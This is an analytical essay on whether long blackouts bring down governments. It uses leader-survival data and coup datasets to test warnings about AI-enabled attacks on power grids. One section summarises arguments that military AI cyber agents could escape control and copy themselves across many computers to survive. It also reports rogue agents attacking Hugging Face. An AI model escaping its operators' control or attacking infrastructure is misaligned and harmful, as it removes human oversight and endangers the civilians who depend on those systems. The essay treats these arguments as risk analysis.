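# When infrastructure failures bring down governments, and what that implies for AI-enabled attacks

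## What does it mean for a government to fall?

Modern states depend on electricity, water, payment and communications networks, and people tend to hold their government responsible for keeping them working. Political scientists have studied what happens to leaders after such networks fail, and after related shocks such as disasters and currency crashes. Their work has drawn new interest because of some warnings that attackers using AI could knock out infrastructure on a scale that destabilises whole countries. These warnings combine a physical step, in which an attack causes a long, widespread failure, with a political step, in which that failure removes a government. Evidence on the political step comes from history and political science, and interpreting it requires clear definitions because "destabilise" can mean at least five different things.

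### Five outcomes

The mildest way for a government to fall is to lose an election. British voters turned Winston Churchill out in July 1945, weeks after victory in Europe. He resigned the day the results came in, and the rules for choosing a prime minister did not change.

A cabinet can also resign between elections. Wim Kok's Dutch government did so in 2002, after a parliamentary debate about Dutch responsibility in the Srebrenica massacre in Bosnia. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, which presents the standard dataset on how national leaders gain and lose power, reports that Kok went on to well-paid seats on company boards. It is less clear whether a government has fallen when the cabinet goes but the leader stays. In Argentina in 1959, the military forced out President Frondizi's cabinet, but Frondizi remained in office.

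Irregular removal is loss of office outside the legal rules, by coup, uprising or foreign force, as when General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla overthrew President Laureano Gómez of Colombia in a 1953 coup. (Archigos differs slightly, putting removal by a foreign state in its own category and counting assassinations as irregular.) Leaders who face irregular removal have much more at stake personally than Kok did. According to Goemans and colleagues, only about a fifth of those removed irregularly by domestic opponents escape exile, prison or death in the following year, which gives such leaders a strong reason to hold on to power.

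Regime change is a change in the rules by which rulers are chosen. In Iran in 1979, for example, a monarchy gave way to a theocracy under a clerical Supreme Leader. Egypt's regime, by contrast, survived the 1981 assassination of Anwar Sadat. His killers hoped to end his secular regime, but Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, took over. In state failure, the central government loses the ability to control territory and carry out basic functions. Somalia had no working central government for years after President Siad Barre fled in January 1991.

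In ordinary usage, a government falls when a leader or cabinet loses office, whether by election, resignation, uprising or coup. Regime change and state failure are separate outcomes that may or may not follow. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

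Confusing the fall of a dictatorship with a transition to democracy can distort a finding. A well-known study by Adam Przeworski and coauthors concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues point out that it measured unbroken stretches of autocracy, so a dictatorship that collapsed into another dictatorship counted as having survived. The study had shown only that crises do not make democratisation more likely.

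### From a failed service to a fallen government

In the usual account of how infrastructure failures lead to political collapse, a service fails, people suffer and blame the government, and they vote or protest against it. The ruling coalition, or the army and police, then either stand by the government or desert it.

The chain from an infrastructure failure to the fall of a government can break at any link. Few people may suffer much, because the failure is short or patchy or because they have generators and cash at home. Those who do suffer may blame the weather, the utility company or a foreign enemy. If they blame the government, the next election may be three years away, or they may be too busy finding water to protest. If they do protest, the police may clear the streets. Elections usually avoid this last obstacle, because a leader who loses and accepts the result leaves office without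 police or soldiers having to change sides.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps after the failure has a 50% chance of following from the one before. The whole chain then completes about 6% of the time. If each step has an 80% chance, the chain completes about 40% of the time. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but they are probably correlated within a country. Where people already blame the government for most things, for example, soldiers may also be less willing to defend it. The chance of the whole chain completing could therefore be tiny in one country and substantial in another.

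Officers or ministers can also use a crisis to seize power without waiting for mass protests, but they still need military support. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. When soldiers join protesters, as in Madagascar in 2025, a government can fall quickly.

### Why leaders need a coalition

The last link in the chain depends on loyalty. The most developed account of loyalty is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several colleagues worked out in the early 2000s. It divides a country's people into nested groups. The selectorate, *S*, is everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

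In an election with universal suffrage, *S* is the whole adult population whether or not the count is honest, but *W* depends on whether it is. If the vote is free and fair, a leader needs the support of a very large number of people, often close to half of those who vote. If officials rig it, a leader needs the generals, the security chiefs, some party bosses and whoever does the counting. This is why coalitions are larger in democracies.

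Coalition size then determines how leaders keep their supporters. They can provide public goods, such as roads or a reliable grid, which benefit everyone, or private goods, such as contracts and jobs, which go only to supporters. Private goods are cheap when a leader has a few thousand supporters, but for ten million they cost so much that public goods become the cheaper way to keep support.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, set out what this does to loyalty. A supporter who deserts to a rival gets a reward now but may not keep a place once the rival has settled in. The theory puts the chance of keeping it at *W/S*. The advantage of a healthy, well-established incumbent is therefore

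$$\delta\,\left(1-\frac{W}{S}\right)(V-U)$$

where δ is the weight that supporters put on the future, *V* is what people inside the coalition receive in the long run and *U* is what people outside it receive. Take a country with ten million adults in the selectorate. If the coalition numbers 10,000, a deserter has a one in a thousand chance of a lasting place under the new leader, and losing the place is costly, because most of the rewards were private. If the coalition numbers five million, the chance is one in two, and losing the place costs little, because most of the rewards were public goods that everyone gets anyway.

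A leader survives a bad performance shock, such as a long power cut, as long as the shock is smaller than this advantage, plus or minus whatever the leader is spending on supporters. The theory therefore implies that a settled autocrat can survive failures that would bring down an elected prime minister. It also implies that a blackout hurts such an autocrat less than one might think, because it destroys a public good and his supporters depend mainly on private ones.

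Anything that makes supporters doubt a leader's future payments threatens him. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this with illness. They found that leaders who were about to die of a chronic disease faced nearly four times the usual risk of removal by domestic opponents. They argue that the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 fell to mass movements partly because both men were visibly ill and their backers saw no point in violently suppressing the protests. On this view, a revolution's success depends more on whether the regime's supporters try to stop it than on the size of the crowd.

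Their figures also show how the manner of leaving office changes with coalition size, which they score from 0 to 1:

| Coalition size | Left by regular means | Irregular removal | Died in office | Removed by a foreign power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (smallest) | 24% | 46% | 13% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 26% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 21% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 86% | 5% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 1 (largest) | 95% | 0.7% | 3% | 0% |
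| All leaders | 71% | 15% | 7% | 2% |

Other political scientists have criticised this five-point scale as a crude measure of who matters to a leader, and the middle rows deserve some caution. But the gap between the top and bottom rows is too wide to be explained by the crudeness of the scale. It is harder to say which kinds of state are most exposed to infrastructure shocks in particular, and regime type is only part of the answer.

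### How often leaders fall anyway

Leaders often lose office. Half of those in the original Archigos data, which covered 1875 to 2004, lasted 729 days or less. One in twenty lost office within three weeks, and one in twenty stayed for more than 16 years.

An annual removal rate is more useful for judging a shock. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's main analysis has 7,955 observations, roughly one per leader per year. It includes 1,005 regular removals (about 13% a year) and 186 irregular ones (about 2.3%). None of the irregular removals happened in countries with the largest coalition size, which account for 1,720 of the observations.

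The 13% overstates how often governments fall, because Archigos puts retirement and term limits in the same category as election defeat. *Regular Turnover Details*, a dataset that supplements Archigos, was built to address this problem. The current version of Archigos, 4.1, stops at the end of 2015.

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Of the 457 attempts they found, 227, or about half, succeeded. If the world had about 150 independent states on average over those 61 years, the average rate was about one attempt per country every 20 years and one successful coup every 40.

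Coup attempts are unevenly spread across countries, though. All 457 took place in 94 states, and 169 of the attempts were in Africa and 12 in Europe. Coups became rarer after a peak in the mid-1960s, then became more common again in Africa, which had 11 successful coups in nine countries and five failed ones between 2020 and the end of 2025, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) put the world total since 1950 at more than 490. In late August 2026 Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger and said substantial revisions were coming, so any exact figure may soon change.

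The number of coups depends heavily on how they are defined. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Powell and Thyne exclude popular uprisings, and they also exclude conspiracies, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. Student protests in South Korea led to President Rhee's resignation in 1960, but a coup dataset does not include this case. A study of whether blackouts bring down governments would miss cases like Rhee's if it looked only at coups.

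The success rate of about one half is also easy to misuse. It covers only actual attempts to remove a leader, and plotters who expect to fail mostly do not try. It does not measure how likely a crisis is to produce an attempt.

### Three ways to misread the evidence

Even an accurate list of governments that fell after long power cuts cannot show how likely that outcome is, because it leaves out the countries that had equally bad power cuts and kept their governments. If a hundred countries had long outages and four governments fell, someone who studied only those four would see a clear pattern of anger, protest and collapse, but the other 96 may have had the anger and protest too. Powell and Thyne make the same complaint about older datasets that recorded only successful coups, which gave researchers no way to find out why other coups fail.

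A blackout and a government's fall can also have a common cause. Grids often fail because officials have stolen the maintenance budget or let the utility go bankrupt, and those same officials have probably also mismanaged the economy and made enemies in the army. If the president falls after a blackout, the blackout may have contributed little. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) handles this by sorting the causes of coups into structural root factors, proximate dynamics and immediate triggers, a scheme it applied to the events of 2025 in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin. In those terms an outage may be a trigger, and a trigger can look decisive even when the root factors were the main cause.

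Bad leaders can cause slow growth, so economists who want to know whether slow growth itself drives leaders from office look for shocks the government did not cause. *Economic growth and political survival* (Burke 2011) uses only the part of growth that came from export prices, trading partners' incomes, rainfall and temperature. Across 160 countries from 1963 to 2001, faster growth from these outside sources made both regular and irregular exits less likely, in democracies and autocracies alike. An attack on a competently run grid would also be an outside shock, more like bad weather than ten years of neglect. Past outages mostly had domestic causes, and for this reason alone they probably overstate the political effect of an attack of the same size.

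The remaining mistake is to read a relative risk as an absolute one. Suppose a study finds that some shock doubles the risk of irregular removal. That may be an important finding, but doubling the average of 2.3% a year gives 4.7%, so about 95 leaders in 100 would still get through the year without a coup or uprising removing them. In a large-coalition democracy, the starting figure is close to zero, and doubling it still leaves it close to zero. Doubling a regular removal rate of 13%, however, would add 13 percentage points. The periods compared must also be the same length. If a study follows governments for three months after a disaster, its results should be compared with three ordinary months, in which the average chance of irregular removal is around 0.6%.

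## What do warnings about AI-enabled attacks claim?

Most warnings about AI and infrastructure concern economic loss, public safety or the balance of power between states. Very few people who issue them claim that an attack would remove a government, and those who come close focus mostly on how an attack would physically disrupt infrastructure.

The official warnings are the most restrained. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued a joint call to action, which the US National Security Agency published as the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*. They expect the most capable AI models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They argue for the first link of the chain, that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and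 shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation. They warn company boards of operational and financial crises and a loss of market trust, but do not mention voters, protest or the stability of governments.

Other recent warnings have a similar scope. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used stolen passwords and commercial AI services to break into devices. The office also found that AI helps defenders spot flaws sooner. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread" within months, according to Rankiteo's *Siemens and OpenAI*. By November, VandeHei and Allen (2026) were reporting in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* that AI's boosters and fiercest critics agreed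 cyber disruptions would become a way of life.

These are claims about frequency. A country could suffer hundreds of small disruptions a year without ever having one widespread and long enough to threaten its government.

### A weapon between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a more alarming case. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper uses "destabilizing" for anything that upsets the balance between great powers. Its list of possible AI "superweapons" includes a cyberweapon that could "suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure". The paper calls this weapon subnuclear because its owner could overpower rivals in most respects but could not stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

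The warnings also cover terrorists and small hostile states. Today only governments and highly skilled operatives can carry out sophisticated sabotage of infrastructure, but AI could give everyone else the expertise they lack. Utilities often leave known software flaws unfixed for years, because the equipment has to run without interruption or the supplier has gone out of business. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has overlooked. An attack that destroyed transformers, some of which take years to replace, could turn a short outage into a long one.

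This is a good argument that attackers will get in, but a weaker one that they could then cause a wide and lasting blackout, because grid operators plan for equipment failures and keep reserves. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University object that many simulated attacks use artificial or outdated grid models that lack the resilience of real grids, and they ask for more plausible assumptions about attackers. They also point out that most simulations assume normal operating conditions, although weaknesses often show up only when a grid is already under stress. Simulations could therefore overstate or understate the damage an attack would do.

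Hendrycks and his coauthors warn that AI-enabled attacks could lead to war. If nobody can tell who launched an attack, they argue, attackers will be bolder and victims may retaliate against the wrong country. They do not claim that the victim's government would lose office. Their discussion of domestic political stability deals with misinformation and jobs lost to automation. They also suggest that AI could protect some rulers, since large-scale surveillance might produce an "unshakable totalitarian regime". In the terms of selectorate theory, a leader who can watch every general and party boss has less to fear from desertion.

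The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* repeats the superweapon argument, in which the balance of power is at risk. It warns that AI systems able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish on their own could threaten harm "comparable with nuclear weapons" and be extremely destabilising.

### Military agents that escape control

Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) that armed forces will build AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction, and may then lose control of them.

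Their argument for the physical step has three parts. First, AI tools could already handle almost every stage of a cyberattack separately by 2025, and the main remaining task was to join them into one reliable system. Second, states have reasons to aim such a system at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilians gives them leverage over an enemy. Smaller powers might also want a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate even if an enemy had killed or cut off their leaders, and if they were racing to acquire one, they might deploy it before testing it properly. Finally, software can copy itself, so an agent spread across thousands of computers would survive until defenders had found every copy, whereas a robot tank without human support runs out of fuel.

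Dubber and Lazar reject the objection that AI agents are too brittle to work unsupervised. They argue that computer networks are far more orderly than battlefields, and that even the crude worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017. This is only partly convincing, because those worms spread quickly and destroyed a great deal of data but did not keep a national grid down for days. Dubber and Lazar also argue that a large AI model could copy itself unnoticed, because thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data out of large companies before anyone spotted them. They doubt that a treaty would help, since inspectors cannot easily verify who has a cyberweapon and leaked code spreads in a way that uranium does not.

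Loss of control over AI agents has become less speculative since those warnings appeared. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter describes an attack by rogue OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Dubber and Lazar explain the political effect of an attack through coercion, in which one state threatens another's civilians to make their government change course. This works by making a sitting government give in, so it does not require the government to fall. They measure catastrophe by losses and put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the bottom of the scale. Their only example aimed directly at domestic politics is an operation against a country's election systems, which would disrupt the choice of a government without causing a blackout.

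### Where the government's own survival comes in

Some writers describe a society breaking down. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, an essay published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, opens with an imagined scene from 2030. The power is out across much of the United States, banks and petrol stations have stopped working, hospitals are running down their backup supplies, and Americans "begin to panic". Andrew Faulhaber, a visiting fellow at the think tank, wrote the essay. He argues that AI makes the scene plausible, citing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, and spends the rest of the essay on coordination between federal agencies, the states and private companies.

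Faulhaber argues that attacks will become easier, but he only assumes that an attacker could hit power, banking, telephones and transport at the same time, and that the public would panic. He claims the attacks would harm daily life, security and the economy. The government he describes is confused and slow, but it is still in place at the end, deciding how to respond.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, focuses on deaths and severe economic damage in *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*. The "collapse" in the title refers to water, transport and power systems, not governments.

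The claim that infrastructure failures would undermine a government is most explicit in informal essays on AI risk. They argue that power, payments, hospitals and telephones depend on one another, so a failure in one would spread to the rest, and a government that could not restore them would soon lose its legitimacy. The more careful essays add that the danger is greatest where a government is already weak or divided. For instance, an outage during a disputed election might look like sabotage by a domestic rival, a foreign attack or an accident, and each would call for a different response.

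This warning covers the chain only as far as the third link, blame, and gives no evidence from past outages that blame would follow. It leaves out the remaining links, which are protest or a vote and the loyalty of the army. The caveat about weak governments is sensible, but in such countries the outage may only trigger a collapse that has other causes.

The reinsurance company Munich Re also thinks the failure of transport, water, hospitals and cash machines would end in civil unrest, according to Tom Johansmeyer, who used to run a service that tallies insurers' catastrophe losses. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) calls the chain from cyberattack to blackout to social chaos "seductively intuitive" and says that history does not support it. He is sceptical of both links, and the first, from cyberattack to blackout, is easier to quantify.

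### How large an attack would have to be

The most careful estimate of the physical step comes from Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 study for the research organisation GovAI, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* He considers how much weight AI risk assessments should give to one threat model, an AI-enabled cyberattack on the US grid that causes $100 billion in economic damage. He estimates that an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause that much damage.

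He considered two general routes to such a blackout. In one, attackers physically damage critical grid equipment. In the other, they set off a blackout that cascades from one area to the next and then stop operators from restoring power. He found that attackers are limited by operational capacity, meaning the ability to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. He also found that neither route depends on a single scarce technical skill, so there is no one skill that developers could test for when deciding which AI models to restrict.

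An AI system good enough to let a low-skilled group carry out a $100 billion attack on the grid would probably be capable of worse things in other fields, so the grid would not be the main reason to restrict it. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, and van der Merwe thinks the effect of making it easier for them is unclear, because fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside active conflict. He concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around it, though it is still useful for thinking about smaller attacks. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage look qualitatively easier to him and may make a better threshold.

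An organisation that lacks operational capacity can acquire it. Large teams of AI agents might supply some of it, and this constraint could ease as agents improve.

Van der Merwe's threshold is a sum of money and does not directly measure political effects. A loss of $100 billion would be about a third of one per cent of annual US output, a share that economies often lose in a mild slowdown. A week without power would disrupt people's lives far more than that figure suggests, so any political danger would come more from the outage itself than from the economic loss.

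### The record of attacks on power grids

The largest well-documented blackout from a cyberattack happened in Ukraine in December 2015, when Russian hackers cut power to about 230,000 people for one to six hours. Johansmeyer searched the Council on Foreign Relations' database of 873 cyber operations between 2005 and 2023 and found only eight that destroyed data or sabotaged operations in the energy sector. Some incidents never become public, but a blackout affecting millions would be hard to hide.

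In one near miss, in April 2022, Russian hackers tried and failed to cut off power to about two million people in Ukraine. Their malware included a component meant to slow the restoration of power, which would have made the attack less reversible. Sceptics' main reason for expecting cyber blackouts to be short is reversibility, meaning how quickly and completely a victim can undo the damage. Operators can often restart equipment that a hacker has switched off, but they have to rebuild what a missile has hit. Later that year Russian missiles left 4.5 million Ukrainians without power.

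In December 2025 hackers attacked several smaller sources of power in Poland at once. Polish officials said the attack came very close to causing a blackout and that Russia was probably responsible, according to Energy Storage Wire's *A Polish Grid Attack Exposes an Insurance Gap for Networked Battery Storage*. An attack in July 2026 shut one British power facility for four days without affecting the wider supply, according to *UK Power Facility Cyberattack Shutdown* by the security company TrendAI. As of March 2026 the United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid, but a senior energy official said the threat was intensifying (McDonnell 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*).

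These events can be compared with van der Merwe's scenario in person-days, where one person-day is one person without power for one day. In his scenario, 100 million people lose power for seven days, or 700 million person-days. The 2015 attack cut power to 230,000 people for between one and six hours, or roughly 10,000 to 60,000 person-days.

| Event | People | Duration | Person-days | Share of 700 million |
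|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine cyberattack, 2015 | 230,000 | 1 to 6 hours | 10,000 to 60,000 | 1/73,000 to 1/12,000 |
| Failed Ukraine cyberattack, 2022, had it worked for a full day | 2 million | 1 day (assumed) | 2 million | 1/350 |
| Accidental blackout, US and Canada, 2003 | 50 million | about 29 hours | 60 million | 1/12 |
| GovAI's $100 billion scenario | 100 million | 7 days | 700 million | 1 |

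Van der Merwe puts the gap between his scenario and the worst grid cyberattack on record at "four orders of magnitude", or a factor of about 10,000. The factor is 12,000 if everyone affected in Ukraine lost power for the full six hours, and 73,000 if they lost it for only one. His estimate is therefore about right for six-hour outages but too low for one-hour outages.

The scenario affects about 435 times as many people as the 2015 attack and lasts 28 to 168 times as long. The duration may be harder for attackers to achieve than the scale, because operators work to restore power throughout an outage.

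Past attacks are only a loose guide to future ones, because most of the attackers may have just wanted to send a signal, and nearly all of the attacks in the database came before AI agents could hack well. But anyone who predicts a blackout affecting 100 million people is predicting an increase of four orders of magnitude, and should explain how attackers would achieve it.

### What a huge blackout would cost

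The best-known figures for the damage come from a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. *Business Blackout* describes a scenario in which hackers damage generators in the north-eastern United States and leave 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC without power. The estimated total cost to the US economy is $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

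Cambridge Judge Business School described the attack as improbable but technically possible, and Lloyd's never presented it as a forecast. Fortune (2015) reported a benchmark return period of one in 200, or about a 0.5% chance a year. European insurance regulation uses the same standard to decide how much capital insurers must hold, so the number may reflect that convention more than any estimate of what hackers will do.

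Johansmeyer objects that Lloyd's cost estimates are too high compared with past losses. The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion. The Lloyd's scenario affects fewer than twice as many people, and he cannot see how it could cause more than 24 times the damage. He adds that no cyber incident had cost more than $40 billion, and that all the catastrophic ones from 1998 to 2024 together had cost about $326 billion. Lloyd's lower estimate for a single attack is three-quarters of that total.

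His comparison accounts for the number of people affected but not for how long they were without power. Fortune put the length of the Lloyd's blackout at about four days, which gives some 370 million person-days, around six times as many as in 2003. The Lloyd's blackout is about four times as expensive as the 2003 one per person-day, compared with 13 times per person affected. Inflation between 2003 and 2015 explains some of the remaining difference.

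The 2003 figure may also be too low a guide. That blackout did little lasting damage to equipment, and it ended before most backup generators ran out of fuel. Many areas got their power back well before 29 hours had passed, so dividing the total cost by the blackout's length understates the cost of each day without power. Each extra day probably costs more than the one before, as food spoils, water pumps stop and firms run out of cash. Lloyd's figure also includes modelled effects on the wider economy, which are harder to check than direct losses.

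In van der Merwe's estimate, the size of blackout needed to reach $100 billion in damage depends on the assumed cost per person-day. His figures imply about $140, while the 2003 blackout cost at most about $165 and Lloyd's milder version implies about $650. At Lloyd's rate, an attack would need to cause only 150 million person-days of blackout to reach $100 billion, but that is still more than 2,500 times the size of the 2015 attack. So the uncertainty about costs is large, but much smaller than the gap between the $100 billion scenario and the 2015 attack.

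At van der Merwe's own rate, a $10 billion attack would cause about 70 million person-days without power, close to the total for the 2003 blackout. This is his easier case, and it is still over 1,000 times larger than any blackout hackers caused in 2015, but ordinary accidents have caused blackouts on that scale.

### Who would attempt it

Van der Merwe's view that the threat of retaliation restrains the most capable states has support from Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. Chinese government-linked hackers have already gained access to US infrastructure, but Nakasone told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that such governments know the United States might answer a direct attack with more than cyber weapons. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes the same restraint in its scenario for a large grid attack. The attacker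 wants to inflict billions of dollars in losses and "deal a blow to public confidence" without doing enough damage to trigger unequivocal retaliation.

About a million customers lose power in that scenario. If each customer represents two or three people and the outage lasts a full week, that is 14 to 21 million person-days without power, or 2% to 3% of van der Merwe's figure. Public confidence is the model's only openly political target, and losing some of it is much less serious for a government than being removed from office.

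But deterrence works badly against an attacker who expects to remain anonymous, the danger Hendrycks and his coauthors stress, and not at all against an agent that has escaped its owner's control. The experts Axios interviewed thought accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried about AI systems that carry out attacks, detect them, and feed their findings to fallible human decision-makers.

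Deterrence also weakens once a conflict has begun, or when the target cannot hit back. On 3 January 2026 the United States hacked Venezuela's grid and caused a blackout, according to Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela’s grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026). President Nicolás Maduro fell from power the same day because American forces captured him. The blackout supported that raid, so the episode offers no evidence about whether an outage can turn a population or an army against its own government.

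## Do blackouts cause unrest or cost leaders votes?

Single blackouts in rich countries have rarely caused riots, even when they lasted for days. Repeated power cuts in poorer countries have led to protests more often. Some incumbents have lost votes afterwards, but it is hard to say how many they lost because of the power cuts, since shortages tend to come with inflation, unemployment and corruption scandals.

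### Calm and riots after American blackouts

Johansmeyer, who doubts that blackouts lead to social chaos, compared three outages to test the idea. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada affected about 50 million people, and Hurricane Ida in 2021 cut power to fewer people for much longer. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut power for six hours at most, so it is weak evidence of how people react to a long outage.

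New York had very little looting during the August 2003 blackout, even though the traffic lights failed and the subway stopped in the heat. Restaurants sold off food before it spoiled, and neighbours held parties on their front steps.

Ida was much harder to live through. It cut power to more than a million households in Louisiana, many of them for over a week in extreme heat, and more than 80 people died from direct and indirect causes. Hurricane Laura had hit the state a year earlier, and Covid-19 was still straining its hospitals. Johansmeyer found no unrest there either.

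He also checked the insurance database he used to run, which lists American catastrophes since 1949. It contains no case of a natural disaster leading to civil unrest, although several hurricanes cut power to millions of people. But the database records insured losses, so it would include burned shops but not a peaceful march on a governor's mansion.

The well-known exception is the New York blackout of 1977. On the night of 13 July, lightning strikes left about nine million people without power for 25 hours, and looting and arson broke out across the city. EE Power's *The 10 Most Notorious Blackouts in History* cites a congressional estimate of $300 million in damage. According to research that Johansmeyer cites, the unrest may have caused up to 80% of the economic damage.

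New York had been calm during a similar blackout in 1965, and it was calm again in 2003. The 2003 outage also came in summer and lasted slightly longer than the one in 1977, so neither heat nor duration explains the difference. Johansmeyer attributes it to grievances people already had in 1977, when the city was in a fiscal crisis and unemployment was high. That seems plausible, but the 1977 blackout also began at night, when shops were shut and their owners had gone home, while the other two began in the late afternoon. Three blackouts are too few to tell whether the grievances or the timing mattered more.

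The 1977 riots may also have hurt Mayor Abraham Beame, who finished third in the Democratic primary eight weeks later. But he had presided over the city's near-bankruptcy, and federal regulators published a damaging report about it shortly before the vote, so he might well have lost even without the blackout.

### How far the argument travels

Johansmeyer makes a good case that a blackout lasting a day or a week is unlikely to cause riots in the United States or a similar country. He thinks the same is probably true of America's adversaries, but he has much less evidence for this, and his own account of why people riot gives reasons to doubt it.

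According to that account, unrest follows when a disruption inflames existing grievances and leaves people with little to lose. Highly repressive governments suppress it, while full democracies give people other ways to complain. The risk is therefore highest in anocracies, which mix democratic and autocratic features. The best single predictor of unrest is earlier unrest. By these criteria, Louisiana and the north-eastern United States have a fairly low risk, so a comparison drawn mostly from them cannot show how people in an anocracy would react to the same outage.

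He chose American cases partly because the data are better. Some areas of Turkey had no power for two months after the 2023 earthquake, for example, but he judged the event too recent to analyse properly.

All three of his events were also emergencies with a clear beginning and end. Many countries instead have chronic power shortages, and the utility switches off one district after another for months or years, which is called load-shedding. This may be more dangerous politically than a single blackout, even if each cut is short. Neighbours who help each other through one bad night are unlikely to keep it up for a year, and people have time to decide whom they blame and to organise.

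Chronic power shortages have led to protests in countries including Côte d'Ivoire and South Africa. In February 2015, thousands of people marched through Accra, the capital of Ghana, chanting "enough is enough" (Center for Global Development, *Electricity Protests in Africa, US Foreign Policy*, 2015). Cubans and Venezuelans have also protested over long outages.

More violent protests broke out in The Gambia in September 2026, after some residents reported blackouts of up to 48 hours. Protesters in and around the capital, Banjul, burned tyres, built barricades and shouted "Barrow must go!", according to Reuters' *West Africa* (2026). Police used tear gas near President Adama Barrow's official residence. In the town of Farato, protesters gathered outside the vice-president's house and tore up banners at a ruling party office. The protests also spread to Kanifing, the country's largest city,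 and to Brikama and Brufut, according to allAfrica's *Gambia's Power Crisis Boils Over As Anger Reaches Breaking Point* (2026).

This was political unrest even by Johansmeyer's narrow definition, which requires violence or an overtly political purpose. It did not bring down the government, but it shows that the link between power cuts and protest is stronger in some places than his American cases suggest.

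### Measuring the effect on protest

Few researchers have measured how much protest rises when outages get worse. More often, they have started with the protests. In *Demanding Power* (2021), Hossain asked whether energy protests help citizens hold governments to account. A companion paper on Pakistan, also called *Demanding Power* (2021), catalogued the country's energy protests and described accountability after them as possible but contingent.

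A catalogue of protests leaves out power cuts that did not lead to a protest, so it cannot show how often a cut leads to one. That would require a record of outages by place and date, whether or not people protested.

Even with such a record, a simple correlation can mislead. SALDRU's *Less load shedding?*, a study of deaths by a research unit at the University of Cape Town, explains that load-shedding in South Africa has followed the seasons and mostly got worse over time. It will therefore correlate with anything else that is seasonal or rising, even if the two are unconnected. The study jokingly gives ice cream sales and the success of the national rugby team as examples. The same could easily happen with protest, if it rose over the same years because of unemployment.

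The study addresses this by comparing Cape Town with the rest of the country. Cape Town's municipal grid can draw on a pumped-storage hydroelectric plant, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, so the city has had milder cuts. Some districts of the city buy power from the national utility instead and have had longer cuts. Other researchers compared crime on either side of the boundary between the two supply areas and found that ten extra hours of outages a month raised crime by 2.6%.

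Crime is very different from an uprising, and 2.6% is a small increase. But studies of blackouts and protest need this kind of evidence, because people on both sides of the line share a city, a national government and an economy.

### What 34 long blackouts can tell us

A simpler approach is to list the worst blackouts and check what happened to the governments. Johansmeyer cites a 2016 conference paper that found only 34 major blackouts of more than 100 hours worldwide between 1965 and 2015, most of them caused by natural disasters. He does not report the political outcomes.

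Suppose, for illustration, that none of the 34 brought down a government. The risk could still be well above zero, because 34 is a small number. If each blackout had a probability *p* of bringing down a government, and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing no falls at all would be (1 − *p*)³⁴. Statisticians often look for the largest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of this happening:

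$$(1-p)^{34}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/34}\approx 8.4\%$$

Under the rule of three, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95% range for its probability is roughly 3/*n*. Here 3/34 is about 8.8%, close to the exact answer, so 34 blackouts without a government falling would be compatible with any risk from zero to about one in 12. If one government had fallen, the upper limit would be about 13%.

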